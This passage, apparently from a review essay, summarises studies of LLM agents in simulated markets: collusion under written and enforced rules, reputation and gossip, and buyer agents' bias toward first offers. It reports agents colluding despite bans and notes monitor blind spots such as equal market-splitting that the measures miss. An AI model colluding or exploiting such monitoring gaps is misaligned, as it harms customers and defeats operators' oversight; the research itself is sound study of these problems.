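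Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rule against collusion. In the second, the firms' instructions banned it. In the third, software looked for signs of collusion and issued a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs.

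| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The enforced rule reduced collusion in all six pairings. A clause in a marketplace's terms of service is therefore unlikely to reduce collusion much without a penalty.

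The firms did not obey the rules from the start. The software issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 enforced runs, for a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The agents evidently learned from being penalised, whereas the deterrence condition makes the stronger assumption that they foresee penalties. An agent that trades only once, or whose owner deletes it after each job, would not have time to learn this way.

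The study measures collusion by how far each firm specialises in one good and how far one firm dominates the sales of each good. Two firms could also keep prices high by splitting each market equally and both producing less, but these measures would count them as competitive. The enforcement software might still flag them, because it also checks for firms that change their output in step or produce nearly equal quantities for several rounds. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines account for some of that fall. The prices customers paid would be a better test of competition.

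The enforced version also gave the firms more information. Every round, they received a notice explaining what the software was monitoring, whether they were under review and how to return to good standing, while the firms under the written ban saw the same fixed text each time. Some of the improvement may come from this feedback. Sending the notices without collecting fines would show how much.

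Despite these doubts, the effect is far larger than that of monitoring in Ng and Shen's market. This is most likely because the firms could stop colluding when it became expensive, while the fixed defectors could only cheat. Guaranteed exchange is a useful addition to fines because it also protects against agents that never adapt.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reputation did badly in *CoopEval* and in the barter market, but very well in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The study used 20 GPT-4o mini agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also pass on gossip.

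| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The percentages are cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. The results most likely differ from those in *CoopEval* because Ren and colleagues' agents could drop a bad partner. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so their models could respond to a bad record only by defecting, which damaged their own records. Ren and colleagues also made some of their agents public-spirited from the start, which must have raised cooperation.

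Results from the barter market support the same conclusion. Agents saw the same kind of public score in two conditions, and their total utility was 1,105 with the score alone and 1,352 when they could also change their neighbours. The score seems to have been more useful for choosing partners than for discouraging cheating.

Ng and Shen's score was also a weak test of reputation because every agent started with a perfect 1.0, which made each new group of defectors look like the best traders in the market. With a retention factor of 0.9, a defector had to cheat seven times before its score fell below 0.5. Under Dellarocas's rule, newcomers would have started with the worst possible score. Ng and Shen tried only one retention factor, and Ren and colleagues' agents rewrote their opinions in words without a fixed formula, so neither study shows how fast old reputation should fade.

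About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive. An operator that relies on agents to warn each other about cheats could therefore miss most of the misconduct.

### Buyers that accept early offers

A good reputation helps a seller only if buyers compare sellers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how well agents do this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation from Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

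When the software gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list.

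All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. In such a market, an agent that skips its safety checks benefits from both cheaper work and an earlier offer. A lower reputation score would hardly hurt it if buyers accept an offer before seeing a second.

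An operator could reduce the advantage of making the first offer by holding all the offers for a job for a minute and then showing them together in random order, with each seller's record beside its price. Buyers' agents might still favour the first offer on the list, but sellers would have no reason to rush their work to be first.
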